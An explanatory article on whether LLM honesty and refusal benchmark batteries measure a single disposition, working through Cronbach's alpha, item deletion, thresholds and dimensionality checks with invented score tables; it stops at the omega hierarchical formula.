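# Does a battery of honesty or refusal prompts measure one disposition? Internal consistency checks and their limits

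## What is a safety battery, and what would it mean for it to measure one thing?

A safety battery, or suite, is a set of prompts that evaluators give a language model to test how it behaves when honesty or caution is at stake. A human or, more often, another language model grades each answer, and the evaluators combine the grades into one score. In a refusal battery such as HarmBench, the prompts ask for harmful help, and the model earns credit for declining. In an honesty battery such as MASK, the prompts make lying convenient, and the model earns credit for telling the truth.

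Readers tend to treat the resulting number as a property of the model. They conclude that one model is more honest than another, or that it refuses dangerous requests more reliably. That interpretation requires the prompts to measure something in common. Psychologists faced the same problem with exams and questionnaires long ago, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental attributes with tests.

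### How answers become one score

Psychometricians call each scored prompt an item. Each row of the score table holds the scores of one respondent. In a safety battery the respondent is usually a model, although some researchers treat repeated runs of one model, or one model given different personas, as separate respondents.

The table below is invented. In the first item, a seller has told the model to falsely assure customers that a product has a safety certificate. In the second, a manager wants the model to hide a missed deadline from a client. In the third, the model is asked whether it ran a software test that it skipped. In the fourth, a user insists on a wrong sum and wants the model to agree. An honest answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0.

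| Model | Certificate | Deadline | Skipped test | Wrong sum | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The headline score is the average of a row, though real suites often average more than once. In HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford, two language models grade each answer on a five-point rubric. The leaderboard averages those grades within each dataset, then averages the five dataset scores into a single figure (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*). Most suites are simpler. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied on pass-or-fail proportions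 as their main or only metric, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms.

An average doesn't show which items a model passed. Models C and D both score 50% but passed none of the same items. C stays honest when a seller or manager wants someone else deceived, but not when the truth concerns its own work or contradicts the user. D does the reverse. Without D, every model in the table that passes a harder item also passes all the easier ones, so the total alone would show which items a model had passed. With D included, a total of 2 could come from either of two pairs of items. One odd row on four items could easily be luck, but the same split over several hundred items would be hard to attribute to luck and would suggest that the battery measures at least two things.

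A score's construct is the attribute people take it to measure. For these batteries, the construct is a disposition, a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as telling the truth under pressure. Stewart and colleagues call a model's tendency to decline harmful requests "harmful refusal". They consider it a strong candidate for a real attribute because developers train models to decline such requests, a known process that could have produced the tendency.

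They also divide the inference from table to disposition into data, a claim and a warrant. The data are the ones and zeros. The claim is that a higher-scoring model refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant connecting them is the assumption that one construct drives the answers. If several constructs drive the answers, the score can still be computed, but it measures a blend of them.

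### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable to the extent that it is repeatable, and valid if it measures what people take it to measure. A score can easily have one property without the other, and much of the confusion about safety scores comes from treating evidence of reliability as if it established validity.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) distinguishes three forms of repeatability that matter for language models. Test-retest reliability is how stable a score is when the same respondent retakes the test. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between differently worded prompts that mean the same thing. Internal consistency is how strongly answers correlate across items that supposedly measure one construct, and Cronbach's alpha is the usual coefficient for it.

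Language models can fail badly on the second of these. Lin cites a study of moral dilemmas in which changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences that earlier researchers had reported. A score that changes with the labels is poor evidence of anything lasting in the model.

A test can give repeatable scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. Borsboom illustrates this in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, with a bathroom scale. The scale gives nearly the same reading each time a person steps on it, and its readings predict height fairly well because height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but it measures weight. A safety battery's scores could likewise hold steady from run to run while tracking a trait related to honesty rather than honesty itself. *EvalSafetyGap*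 (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes a more ordinary problem, which is that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically leaving out part of what it is supposed to cover.

Yu and colleagues make the same distinction in engineering terms, where precision is the stability of repeated measurements and accuracy is closeness to the true value. Many safety benchmarks report a mean and a standard deviation, which concern precision. An automated judge's verdict typically serves as the true value, and few benchmark developers have checked such verdicts against harm outside the test. A narrow error bar around a safety score therefore does not show that the score is accurate.

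### The causal view of validity

We need a more precise definition of "measures what people take it to measure" before we can test it. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the measurement outcomes.

For an honesty battery, the first condition is that these models have some tendency towards honesty before anyone tests them, and that models can have more or less of it. The second is that model A outscores model E because A has more of it. If A outscores E because A's developer happened to train it on similar prompts, the second condition fails, even if A really is honest.

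Because measurement depends on causes, a strong correlation with the right thing does not prove that a test measures it. In Borsboom's example of a thunderstorm, the loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning may correlate perfectly, since both depend on the discharge and its distance, but an instrument that records loudness does not measure light. Correlation is symmetric and can hold without either thing causing the other, while measurement requires the attribute to cause the reading.

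On the dominant view, however, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, and the argument for that interpretation gets stronger or weaker as evidence accumulates. Lin traces this view to the psychologist Samuel Messick and to the professional *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, takes a similar approach. It examines whether the scores support one particular use, substituting one benchmark's score for another's when a developer ranks models.

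The two camps disagree about whether an unreliable test can be valid. Borsboom holds that a test is either valid or not, and that unreliability doesn't make it invalid. A noisy thermometer is a bad thermometer, but temperature still causes its readings to change. *EvalSafetyGap* takes the more common view that a test must be reliable to be valid.

The disagreement about validity matters less when the question is whether a battery measures a single disposition. Anyone who says a model scored higher because it has a stronger disposition to be honest is making a causal claim. Even a theorist who thinks validity belongs to interpretations will want causal evidence for that interpretation.

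Such evidence can take a long time to gather. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of working memory, which psychologists began to propose in 1974 as something other than short-term memory. It took decades of experiments for the evidence to favour two connected but distinct components. Sühr and colleagues think researchers on language models have a large advantage, because they can change a model's parameters, training data or context and see whether the scores move as the theory predicts. Computing a coefficient from a finished score table involves no such intervention.

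### Two kinds of total

Adding up item scores makes sense under two quite different accounts of how the items relate to the construct, and the arithmetic is the same under both.

In a reflective scale, one underlying attribute causes all the answers. Sühr and colleagues write the relation for each item as a straight line:

$$x_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on item $i$ and $\xi$ is the respondent's position on the attribute. The intercept $\nu_i$ reflects how easy the item is. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the amount by which the item score changes when the attribute changes by one unit, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects the answer. For items that models simply pass or fail, the straight line is only an approximation, but it shows the main consequence clearly. If the leftover terms of two items have nothing to do with each other or with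 the attribute, the only reason for the items to vary together is the attribute they share, so that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \lambda_i\,\lambda_j\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi).$$

If all the loadings on a reflective scale are positive, the model implies that every pair of items is positively correlated, so models that do well on one item will tend to do well on the others. A table of scores can contradict this prediction.

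The strength of the tendency depends on the loadings. Sühr and colleagues compare them for a personality item on which people rate how inventive they are. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 over 100 repeated runs of GPT-4. If the item and the attribute both have a variance of 1, the squared loading is the share of the item's variance that the attribute explains, which is 36% for the people and about 6% for GPT-4. By the formula above, two items with loadings of 0.60 would correlate at 0.36, and two with loadings of 0.25 would correlate at 0.06.

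In a formative index the arrow points the other way. The items make up the construct, and someone has decided which ones belong:

$$\eta = \tau + \sum_i \gamma_i\,y_i + \delta$$

The construct $\eta$ is now a weighted sum of the items $y_i$ with weights $\gamma_i$, plus a constant $\tau$ and a remainder $\delta$ for whatever the items leave out. Socio-economic status is the textbook case. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, describe it as a combination of occupation, education, residence and income. A pay rise improves a person's status rather than resulting from it. They give life stress as another example, with job loss, divorce and a death in the family as items. We don't expect divorce and bereavement to occur together, and an index of stress would be no worse if they were unrelated.

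Formative items may correlate positively, negatively or not at all, so Avila and colleagues consider internal consistency checks inappropriate for them. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, agrees and lists relevant evidence to use instead, including whether the items cover the domain and how much the results change when an item is removed.

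The items in a reflective scale are interchangeable, so removing one should make the score somewhat less precise without changing its meaning, whereas removing an item from an index can change what the total measures. Without the wrong-sum item in the table above, model C rises to 67% and model D falls to 33%. If all four items reflect one disposition, that gap is noise that would average out with more items. If "honesty" is only the evaluator's name for four separate behaviours, removing one changes the definition, and C scores higher than D because the evaluator has stopped counting something D does well.

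An index also needs a reason for its weights. For refusal, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often real users send requests of that kind. They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of prompts involving hate or toxicity. Using the frequency of each kind in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, they estimated exposure at about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. Someone worried about severity would choose other weights, and correlations between the items could not show which choice was right.

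A battery's name does not show what kind of thing its makers meant it to measure. Kruasom observes that "resilience" can refer to a disposition, a set of resources or a constructed index, and "honesty" and "safety" are just as ambiguous. If the makers only wanted an index, a low correlation between items does not invalidate the battery. Stewart and colleagues accept that a score summed over separate behaviours can still rank overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes.

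### What a reader of the score expects

The score alone is not enough when someone uses it to draw conclusions beyond the prompts that produced it. According to Stewart and colleagues, benchmark scores already influence pre-deployment evaluations, procurement guidelines and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's properties. A developer choosing between two models, or a regulator deciding whether one is fit for release, cares little about the 400 prompts in a particular test. They take a higher total to mean that a model is more honest, and they expect this to hold next month, with other users and prompts not yet written.

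If one disposition causes the answers, there is good reason to expect similar results on new prompts, because the same disposition will be at work. If the battery is an index, its total records how the model did on the behaviours the evaluators chose to count, and the model may do well or badly on a new one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that estimated model abilities on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, correlated at −0.56 with those on another safety benchmark, AHB. The two scores can still be averaged, but a buyer who inferred from a good result on one that the model would do well on the other would be wrong more often than right.

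One way to justify the expectation without assuming a single disposition is to treat the items as samples from a domain of behaviour. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) describe this as an alternative to reflective and formative models. If the prompts in a battery were a random sample of those a model receives in use, the average on the battery would forecast the average in use, as in an opinion poll, even if the items were unrelated to one another. The forecast would cover only the average, and only for the same mix of prompts.

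Safety batteries are seldom samples of that kind. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 mostly tested predefined risks with predetermined triggers, and 143 relied on single-turn exchanges. People who extend a score from such a battery to prompts outside it cannot justify doing so by sampling, so they are assuming a common cause, whether or not they have checked for one.

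## How do inter-item correlation, alpha and item deletion work?

The simplest check for a common cause is the inter-item correlation, which measures how closely the scores on two items rise and fall together. It equals the covariance of the two items' scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 when the scores have no linear relation.

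In the invented table of six models, every model that passes the deadline item also passes the certificate item, and the two items correlate at 0.71. The certificate item correlates at 0 with the skipped-test item and at −0.25 with the wrong-sum item. The mean correlation across all six pairs of items is 0.25. A battery of 400 prompts has 79,800 pairs, which is too many to read one by one, and Cronbach's alpha is the most common way to summarize them in one number.

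### Building alpha from the variance of a sum

Alpha starts from how widely the models' total scores vary. For a total $X$ over $k$ items, the variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j)$$

If the items are unrelated, their covariances are zero and the variance of the total score equals the sum of the item variances. If models that score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the totals spread further apart. One minus the ratio of summed item variances to total variance is therefore the share of the total's variance that comes from items varying together.

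That share cannot reach 1, even if all the columns are identical. With $k$ identical columns of variance $v$, the total has variance $k^2v$ and the item variances add up to $kv$, which leaves a share of $1 - 1/k$. Multiplying by $k/(k-1)$ stretches the scale so that identical items score exactly 1:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}\right)$$

In the six-model table the item variances are 0.22, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.22, which add up to 0.94. The totals have a variance of 1.67. Alpha is then 4/3 × (1 − 0.94/1.67), or about 0.58.

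For a pass-or-fail item, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the proportion of models that pass. Substituting this into the formula gives KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937 and which most safety batteries would need. Alpha depends on differences among the models in the table, so a saturated item, which no longer separates them, cannot raise it. If all six models passed a fifth item, that item would have no variance and would leave the bracket unchanged, but the multiplier would drop from 4/3 to 5/4 and alpha from 0.58 to 0.54.

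Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, credit Cronbach with renaming an existing method, now known as Cronbach's alpha, and persuading psychologists that it solved a practical problem. Until the 1950s, researchers mostly estimated reliability by splitting a test into halves and correlating the two half-scores, so the estimate depended on the split. Cronbach (1951), in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, showed that alpha is the mean of the coefficients from all possible splits.

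Four items can be split into pairs in three ways, so the claim is easy to check on the invented table. The split-half coefficient here is four times the covariance between the halves, divided by the variance of the total. *What Is Coefficient Alpha?* (Cortina, 1993) attributes this version to Flanagan and Rulon. Two of the splits give 0.87 and 0.80. The third, which pairs the certificate item with the deadline item and the skipped test with the wrong sum, gives 0.07. The mean of all three is 0.58, the same as alpha. Someone who saw only alpha would not know that one split produced two nearly unrelated scores.

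### Why long batteries get high alphas

A variant of the formula shows more directly what alpha depends on. Rescale every item to a variance of 1, so that covariances become correlations, and write $\bar r$ for the mean inter-item correlation. The total then has variance $k + k(k-1)\bar r$, and the formula reduces to

$$\alpha_{\text{std}} = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

This is standardised alpha. Cortina recommends it only when evaluators rescale the items before adding them. The original version suits a battery that adds raw scores, because items with more variance then influence the total more. The two values are often close, as in the six-model table (0.58 and 0.57). Statistical programs print both, and *The Relationship Between Unstandardized and Standardized Alpha, True Reliability* warns of the temptation to report whichever is larger.

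The standardised form contains only two quantities, the number of items and their mean correlation:

| Mean inter-item correlation | 5 items | 20 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A hundred items that correlate at only 0.1 have a higher alpha than five items that correlate at 0.5. Doubling the number of items doubles the number of item variances that add up to the total score's variance, but roughly quadruples the number of covariances. With enough items, the covariances therefore make up most of that variance even when the correlations are weak. Cortina shows that an alpha of 0.80 requires a mean correlation of 0.57 with three items but only 0.28 with ten. With 400 items, a mean correlation of 0.01 is enough.

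Alpha rises with length because averaging over more items cancels more noise, and a longer battery would rank the same models more repeatably. But a high alpha doesn't show that the individual prompts are good measures of the disposition. In the personality item that Sühr and colleagues studied, the attribute explained about 6% of the variance in GPT-4's answers. A hundred items of that quality, all reflecting one attribute, would still have an alpha of 0.87. The mean inter-item correlation is a better guide to how much the prompts have in common, and readers can't recover it from alpha unless the report also gives the number of items.

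### When alpha equals reliability

Alpha estimates reliability as classical test theory defines it. The theory splits every observed score into a true score and random error. A respondent's true score is the average score it would get over endless independent repetitions of the same test under the same conditions. Reliability is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from differences in true scores, which is also the correlation between two parallel versions of the test.

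A single score table does not contain the true scores, so computing alpha involves a substitution. The true-score variance of the total has $k^2$ terms. Of these, $k(k-1)$ are covariances between different items, and the table supplies them directly if the errors are uncorrelated. The other $k$ are the true-score variances of the single items, which the table can't supply, because each item's observed variance mixes real differences with noise. Alpha is what results from filling those $k$ gaps with the average covariance $\bar c$:

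$$\alpha = \frac{k^2\,\bar c}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

The substitution is exact when all the items have the same loading, that is, when a given change in the disposition moves every item score by the same amount. Psychometricians call this essential tau-equivalence. The items may still differ in difficulty and noise.

Alpha uses the average covariance between items to estimate the average item variance due to the disposition, and this estimate is too low when loadings are unequal. Suppose four items have variances of 1, uncorrelated errors and loadings of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on a single disposition. Each item's variance due to the disposition is its squared loading. These squares average 0.45, while the covariances between items average 0.33. Alpha is 0.66 and reliability is 0.72. If all four loadings were 0.6, both would be 0.69. The average squared loading is never less than the average product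 of loadings from different items, so alpha is a lower bound on reliability when errors are uncorrelated.

Sijtsma and Pfadt point out that pass-or-fail items with different pass rates cannot satisfy the condition. Alpha is therefore below the reliability for most safety batteries, though often only slightly. In simulations that Sijtsma and Pfadt review, a close relative of alpha was too low by at most 0.002 when the items shared one dimension and by at most 0.072 when they shared two.

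In principle, alpha can be close to 0 even when a total score is almost perfectly reliable. Sijtsma and Pfadt imagine adding together people's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar level. Alpha is close to 0 because the three are almost unrelated, but the sum is reliable because each measurement would come out much the same on a second attempt. Similarly, a language model with the randomness in its sampling turned off gives nearly the same answers every time, so a battery of unrelated prompts would produce repeatable totals with a low alpha. Cronbach (1978), in *Citation Classics*, described alpha as the "consistency of persons, over items, holding occasion fixed", so checking whether a score is stable over time requires a second run.

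Positively correlated errors have the opposite effect and inflate alpha. For example, if four items each have a variance of 1 and a loading of 0.5, the disposition gives each pair a covariance of 0.25. If two of the items also share a scenario that adds 0.5 to their covariance, alpha is 0.67, although the disposition accounts for only half of the variance in the total score.

Many psychometricians conclude from cases like this that alpha can exceed reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt disagree. They argue that classical theory counts anything that would recur if the same respondents retook the same test as part of the true score, including the effect of a shared scenario. Reliability then means only repeatability, and alpha is still a lower bound on reliability. Their critics define reliability as the share of variance that the intended attribute explains. Both definitions are coherent, but only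 the critics' definition bears on whether the score reflects honesty. The alpha of 0.67 in the example overstates reliability in that sense.

### Finding the item that doesn't fit

Alpha describes a whole battery. To find out which items hold it back, test developers look at two further statistics for each item.

The item-rest correlation is the correlation between one item and the sum of all the others. Statistical software often labels it the "corrected item-total correlation". The correction leaves the item out of the total, because an item always correlates to some extent with a sum that includes it. Alpha if item deleted is alpha recomputed without the item. If it is higher than the original alpha, the usual advice is to consider dropping the item.

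Researchers still apply these statistics as rules for removing items. *Revision of the Hypomania Checklist-32 with a sample of Chinese psychiatric inpatients*, a study of a questionnaire about elevated mood, sets 0.3 as the minimum item-rest correlation for keeping an item. Under its criteria, any item whose deletion raises alpha significantly should also be removed, and the researchers dropped one item from the questionnaire's second factor for that reason.

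Suppose an honesty battery has five items. Four correlate at 0.5 with each other, and the fifth correlates at 0.1 with each of the four. Six of the ten pairs then correlate at 0.5 and four at 0.1, so the mean correlation is 0.34. Standardised alpha is 5 × 0.34 / (1 + 4 × 0.34), or 0.72. Deleting the fifth item raises the mean correlation to 0.5 and alpha to 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.80.

| Item removed | Its item-rest correlation | Alpha after removal |
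|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.72 |
| Any one of the first four | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| The fifth | 0.13 | 0.80 |

The fifth item stands out on both statistics. With the other four items unchanged, keeping it would raise alpha only if it correlated at more than 0.36 with each of them, which is quite a demanding standard. An item that correlated at 0.3 with every other item would still be a candidate for deletion, even though those correlations would count as evidence for a common cause.

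### What pruning does to a battery

Now suppose the first four items are factual questions in a neutral setting, and the fifth is the only one in which someone pushes the model to lie. Deleting the fifth raises alpha from 0.72 to 0.80, but the battery no longer tests honesty under pressure. Its title and score would look the same, so a reader who wanted to know whether the model tells the truth when lying is convenient might not notice that the remaining items don't measure this.

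The pruned score can also be worse at predicting behaviour outside the test. Suppose evaluators later measure how honest the same models are when real users pressure them, and this measure correlates at 0.5 with the pressure item and at 0.1 with each of the other four. It then correlates at 0.26 with the five-item total but only 0.13 with the four-item total. Pruning halves the correlation while raising alpha, the statistic that write-ups usually report. With other numbers, prediction could improve, for instance if the fifth item were a badly worded prompt that nobody could grade properly. Alpha would be the same in both cases, so someone has to read the item to tell whether it is defective or the only one that covers an important situation.

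If the battery has only one pressure item, it makes sense to write more. Adding three that correlated at 0.5 with the existing one and at 0.1 with the neutral items would bring the battery to eight items. Alpha would be 0.75 for all eight and 0.80 for each group of four. Cronbach recommended dividing a test that contains distinct subtests before calculating alpha, which here would mean reporting two honesty scores.

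Deleting items to raise alpha can lower reliability. *Reliability if deleted, not 'alpha if deleted'* (Raykov, 2007) shows that alpha if item deleted can be misleading when items have unequal loadings. Alpha then understates reliability by an amount that depends on the loadings, and removing an item changes that amount. This could easily happen in a battery that mixes grading scales. Suppose three items, graded on a wide scale, each have a loading of 1 and an error variance of 1, while a fourth, graded on a narrow scale, has a loading of 0.2 and an error variance of 0.02. Deleting the fourth item raises alpha from 0.72 to 0.75, but reliability falls from 0.77 to 0.75 because most of that item's small variance was signal. Instead of comparing alphas, Raykov proposes estimating the shortened test's reliability directly, with a range of plausible values. *Cronbach's Coefficient Alpha* (Cho and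 Kim, 2015) lists the belief that this kind of deletion always improves reliability among six common misconceptions about alpha.

All of these examples use exact correlations, but evaluators only have estimates from a limited number of respondents, so the items they select depend partly on chance. If an item's true item-rest correlation is 0.3, the usual approximation puts the observed value between about −0.16 and 0.66 in 95% of samples of 20 independent models, and between 0.17 and 0.42 in 95% of samples of 200. With 20 models, a developer who discards every item below 0.3 will lose many sound items and keep some poor ones that happened to correlate with the rest.

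The six-model table shows how fragile the choice of which item to delete can be. Deleting either the wrong-sum item or the certificate item raises alpha by exactly the same amount, from 0.58 to 0.61. Deleting the wrong-sum item puts model C ahead of model D, as before, while deleting the certificate item puts D ahead by the same margin. A single different grade would break the tie in alpha. If model B had passed the wrong-sum item, alpha would start at 0.73, rise to 0.79 without the certificate item, and fall to 0.61 without the wrong-sum item.

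Alpha is too high when it is computed on the same sample used to select the items, because the items kept are the ones that agreed best in that sample. Kopalle and Lehmann (1997), in *Alpha Inflation?*, simulated this with different numbers of items, numbers kept, true correlations and sample sizes, and concluded that the inflation can be substantial. It was worse when the sample was smaller, when the developer kept a smaller fraction of the original items, and when the items differed more in how strongly they truly correlated with the total. Someone who writes several hundred prompts, tries them on a couple of dozen models and keeps the best fifty would have at least the first two problems, a small sample and a small fraction of items kept.

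This inflation comes from choosing the items and computing alpha on the same data. Small samples alone don't cause it. Sijtsma and Pfadt give a formula for the average error in alpha before any items are deleted, assuming equal loadings and normally distributed scores. Under those conditions, alpha is too low on average. With 10 respondents and a true alpha of 0.80, the average estimate would be about 0.74. Developers can remove the inflation by selecting items on one half of the models and computing alpha on the other half, although with two dozen models neither half would be very informative.

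The effect of a deletion rule also depends on the length of the battery. In *Revisiting the Usage of Alpha in Scale Evaluation*, Xiao, Hau and Wang (2024) object to holding short and long scales to the same benchmark, because a poor item does more damage in a short scale. They suggest that when shortening a scale, developers can drop an item if alpha "increases or decreases by less than .02", a rule they intend especially for short scales. In a battery of 100 items with a mean correlation of 0.1, removing a typical item changes alpha by less than 0.001. A tolerance of 0.02 would therefore let a developer delete almost any single prompt from such a battery, including the only one of its kind.

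### Where the thresholds come from

Most researchers who prune are trying to reach a number, usually 0.70. They tend to cite Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory* for it. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, went back to the book and found that Nunnally had tied the standard to the use of the score:

| Use of the score | Reliability that Nunnally recommended in 1978 |
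|---|---|
| Early stages of research | 0.70 |
| Basic research | 0.80 |
| Important decisions about specific scores | At least 0.90, preferably 0.95 |

Nunnally's lowest threshold, 0.70 for early-stage research, had been 0.50 or 0.60 in the 1967 edition. He was writing about reliability in general, and the passage doesn't mention alpha. Lance and colleagues looked at how 11 management and psychology journals cited the 1978 edition between 2000 and 2004, and found 40 citations for the 0.70 rule. Only four concerned scale development or early-stage research, the setting Nunnally had in mind. Another 26 concerned basic or applied research, for which he had recommended higher reliability.

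Nunnally wanted higher reliability for consequential scores because of the size of the error that remains. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$. If models' scores on a refusal battery have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a reliability of 0.70 leaves a standard error of 5.5 points on each model's score, and 0.90 still leaves 3.2. At either reliability, a developer choosing between two models would learn little from a 4-point difference in their scores. Cortina makes the same point with the SAT, an American university admissions test, which is reliable enough to distinguish a score of 750 from 450 but not from 749.

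By Nunnally's standards, a battery that helps decide whether a company releases a model belongs in the last row of the table. A battery can easily reach an alpha of 0.90, since a hundred prompts with a mean correlation of 0.1 are enough. In the last edition of the book (1994), Nunnally and Bernstein kept the thresholds and added a warning, which Lance and colleagues quote: "never switch to a less valid measure simply because it is more reliable."

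## What do high and low coefficients show about a single disposition?

Nunnally's thresholds are about precision, but many researchers also conclude from a high alpha that the items all measure the same thing. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes a team that found alphas between 0.90 and 0.92 for a questionnaire and concluded that it "is measuring one construct". Sijtsma (2009), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness*, argues that alpha can't support that inference. He suspects the misreading survives because a single number covering both reliability and validity would be convenient.

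The property these researchers want is unidimensionality. A set of items is unidimensional if a single underlying variable explains the correlations among them.

### Two dispositions with an alpha of 0.86

Suppose a battery has ten refusal items and ten honesty items, and each item correlates at 0.5 with the others in its set and at 0 with items in the other set. A model's refusal score then does not predict its honesty score, and an evaluator who adds up all 20 items is combining scores for two unrelated dispositions.

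Of the 190 pairs of items, 90 fall within a set, so the mean correlation is 0.24 and alpha is 0.86. Every item-rest correlation is 0.45, above the usual cutoff of 0.3. Deleting any one item lowers alpha to 0.855, so no item seems worth removing.

A battery of 20 items that all reflect one disposition, with every pair correlating at 0.24, would produce exactly the same output:

| Statistic | Two unrelated dispositions | One disposition |
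|---|---|---|
| Correlations between items | 0.5 within sets, 0 between | 0.24 for every pair |
| Mean correlation | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Alpha | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Item-rest correlation, every item | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Alpha after deleting any item | 0.855 | 0.855 |

The routine checks fail here because they all depend on sums of correlations, and equal sums give both batteries the same statistics. A refusal item has an item-rest correlation of 0.45 because it correlates strongly with nine items and not at all with the other ten. An item in the comparison battery has the same value because it correlates more weakly with all 19.

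But the two batteries are very different for someone choosing between models. In the mixed battery, a model that passes nine refusal items and three honesty items ties with one that passes three refusal items and nine honesty items. The total correlates at 0.71 with each of the two set scores, so it reflects both equally. An evaluator who thinks to split the battery by topic will find one clue that it measures more than one disposition. Each set of ten items has an alpha of 0.91, which is higher than the alpha for all 20. If the battery measured one disposition, halving it should lower alpha.

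Psychometricians have published many examples of tests that have a high alpha but measure more than one dimension. Cortina calculated alphas for tests made of two or three unrelated dimensions. With two dimensions and more than 14 items, alpha reached 0.70 even when items on the same dimension correlated at only 0.30. He also describes a simulation by Green, Lissitz and Mulaik (1977) with ten items and five unrelated factors. Each item drew equally on two of the factors, and no two items drew on the same pair. Alpha was 0.81, even though a third of the correlations between items were zero.

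According to Cortina, a high alpha means that little of the variance in the total score is specific to single items, because most of it comes from factors that several items share. It does not show whether one factor is common to the whole battery. Schmitt (1996) marked this difference by using "internal consistency" for interrelated items and "homogeneity" for unidimensional items. Sijtsma doubts that this distinction settles much, since nobody has defined internal consistency precisely. In a later reply, *Delimiting coefficient alpha from internal consistency and unidimensionality*, Sijtsma assigns both concepts to validity because they concern what a test measures.

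### Tools that can detect a second dimension

The easiest remedy is to look at the correlations that alpha averages. In the mixed battery, 90 pairs correlate at 0.5 and 100 at 0, and no pair is near the mean of 0.24. Cortina considers the spread of the correlations far more informative about dimensionality than the size of alpha. He compares two four-item tests that both have a standardised alpha of 0.63. In the first, every pair correlates at 0.30. In the second, two pairs correlate at 0.70 and the other four at 0.10, which suggests two dimensions.

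The spread of correlations between items is hard to interpret when there are few respondents. Among 24 independent models, two unrelated items can easily correlate at 0.3 or −0.3 by chance, so the pairs with a true correlation of 0 and those with a true correlation of 0.5 would partly overlap in a histogram. Sorting the correlation table by topic helps if the evaluator already has a good guess about how the items divide.

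#### Eigenvalues and parallel analysis

Principal component analysis doesn't require a guess. It finds the weighted sum of item scores that varies most across models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has accounted for all the variance. Each component's variance is its eigenvalue. When every item has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of items, so a component with an eigenvalue of 5 in a 20-item battery accounts for a quarter of the variance.

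In the mixed battery, the two largest eigenvalues are both 5.5 and the other 18 are 0.5. In the single-disposition battery, the largest is also 5.5, but the next is only 0.76. Because the largest eigenvalue is the same in both, we have to look at how quickly the eigenvalues fall to tell the batteries apart.

Real data never give such clean numbers, because chance correlations make some eigenvalues large even when the items are unrelated. For 20 unrelated items, the largest eigenvalue would typically be about 1.3 with 1,000 respondents and about 3.3 with 24. The Kaiser criterion, an old rule of thumb, counts every component with an eigenvalue above 1 as a dimension, so applying it to unrelated items would yield several dimensions.

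Parallel analysis replaces that fixed cutoff with a simulated benchmark. The analyst generates many tables of random, unrelated scores, with the same number of rows and columns as the real table, and computes their eigenvalues. The largest real eigenvalue is compared with the largest from each random table, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. In the variant that Braeken and van Assen (2016) describe as the most recommended, the analyst keeps components in order until one has an eigenvalue that does not exceed the 95th percentile of the corresponding random ones.

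#### Factor analysis and omega hierarchical

Factor analysis models only the variance that items share, whereas principal components summarise all the variance in the items, including noise. It extends the straight-line equation for a reflective scale by letting each item load on several underlying variables, or factors. In the mixed battery, each item would load 0.71 on the factor for its own set and 0 on the other. An analyst can also fit one-factor and two-factor models and compare how well they reproduce the observed correlations.

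A battery may well have some of both, with a general factor that affects every item and group factors that affect only some. Zinbarg, Revelle and colleagues (2005), in *Cronbach's α, Revelle's β, and McDonald's ωH*, define omega hierarchical as the share of the total score's variance that comes from the general factor:

$$\omega_h = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_{gi}\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

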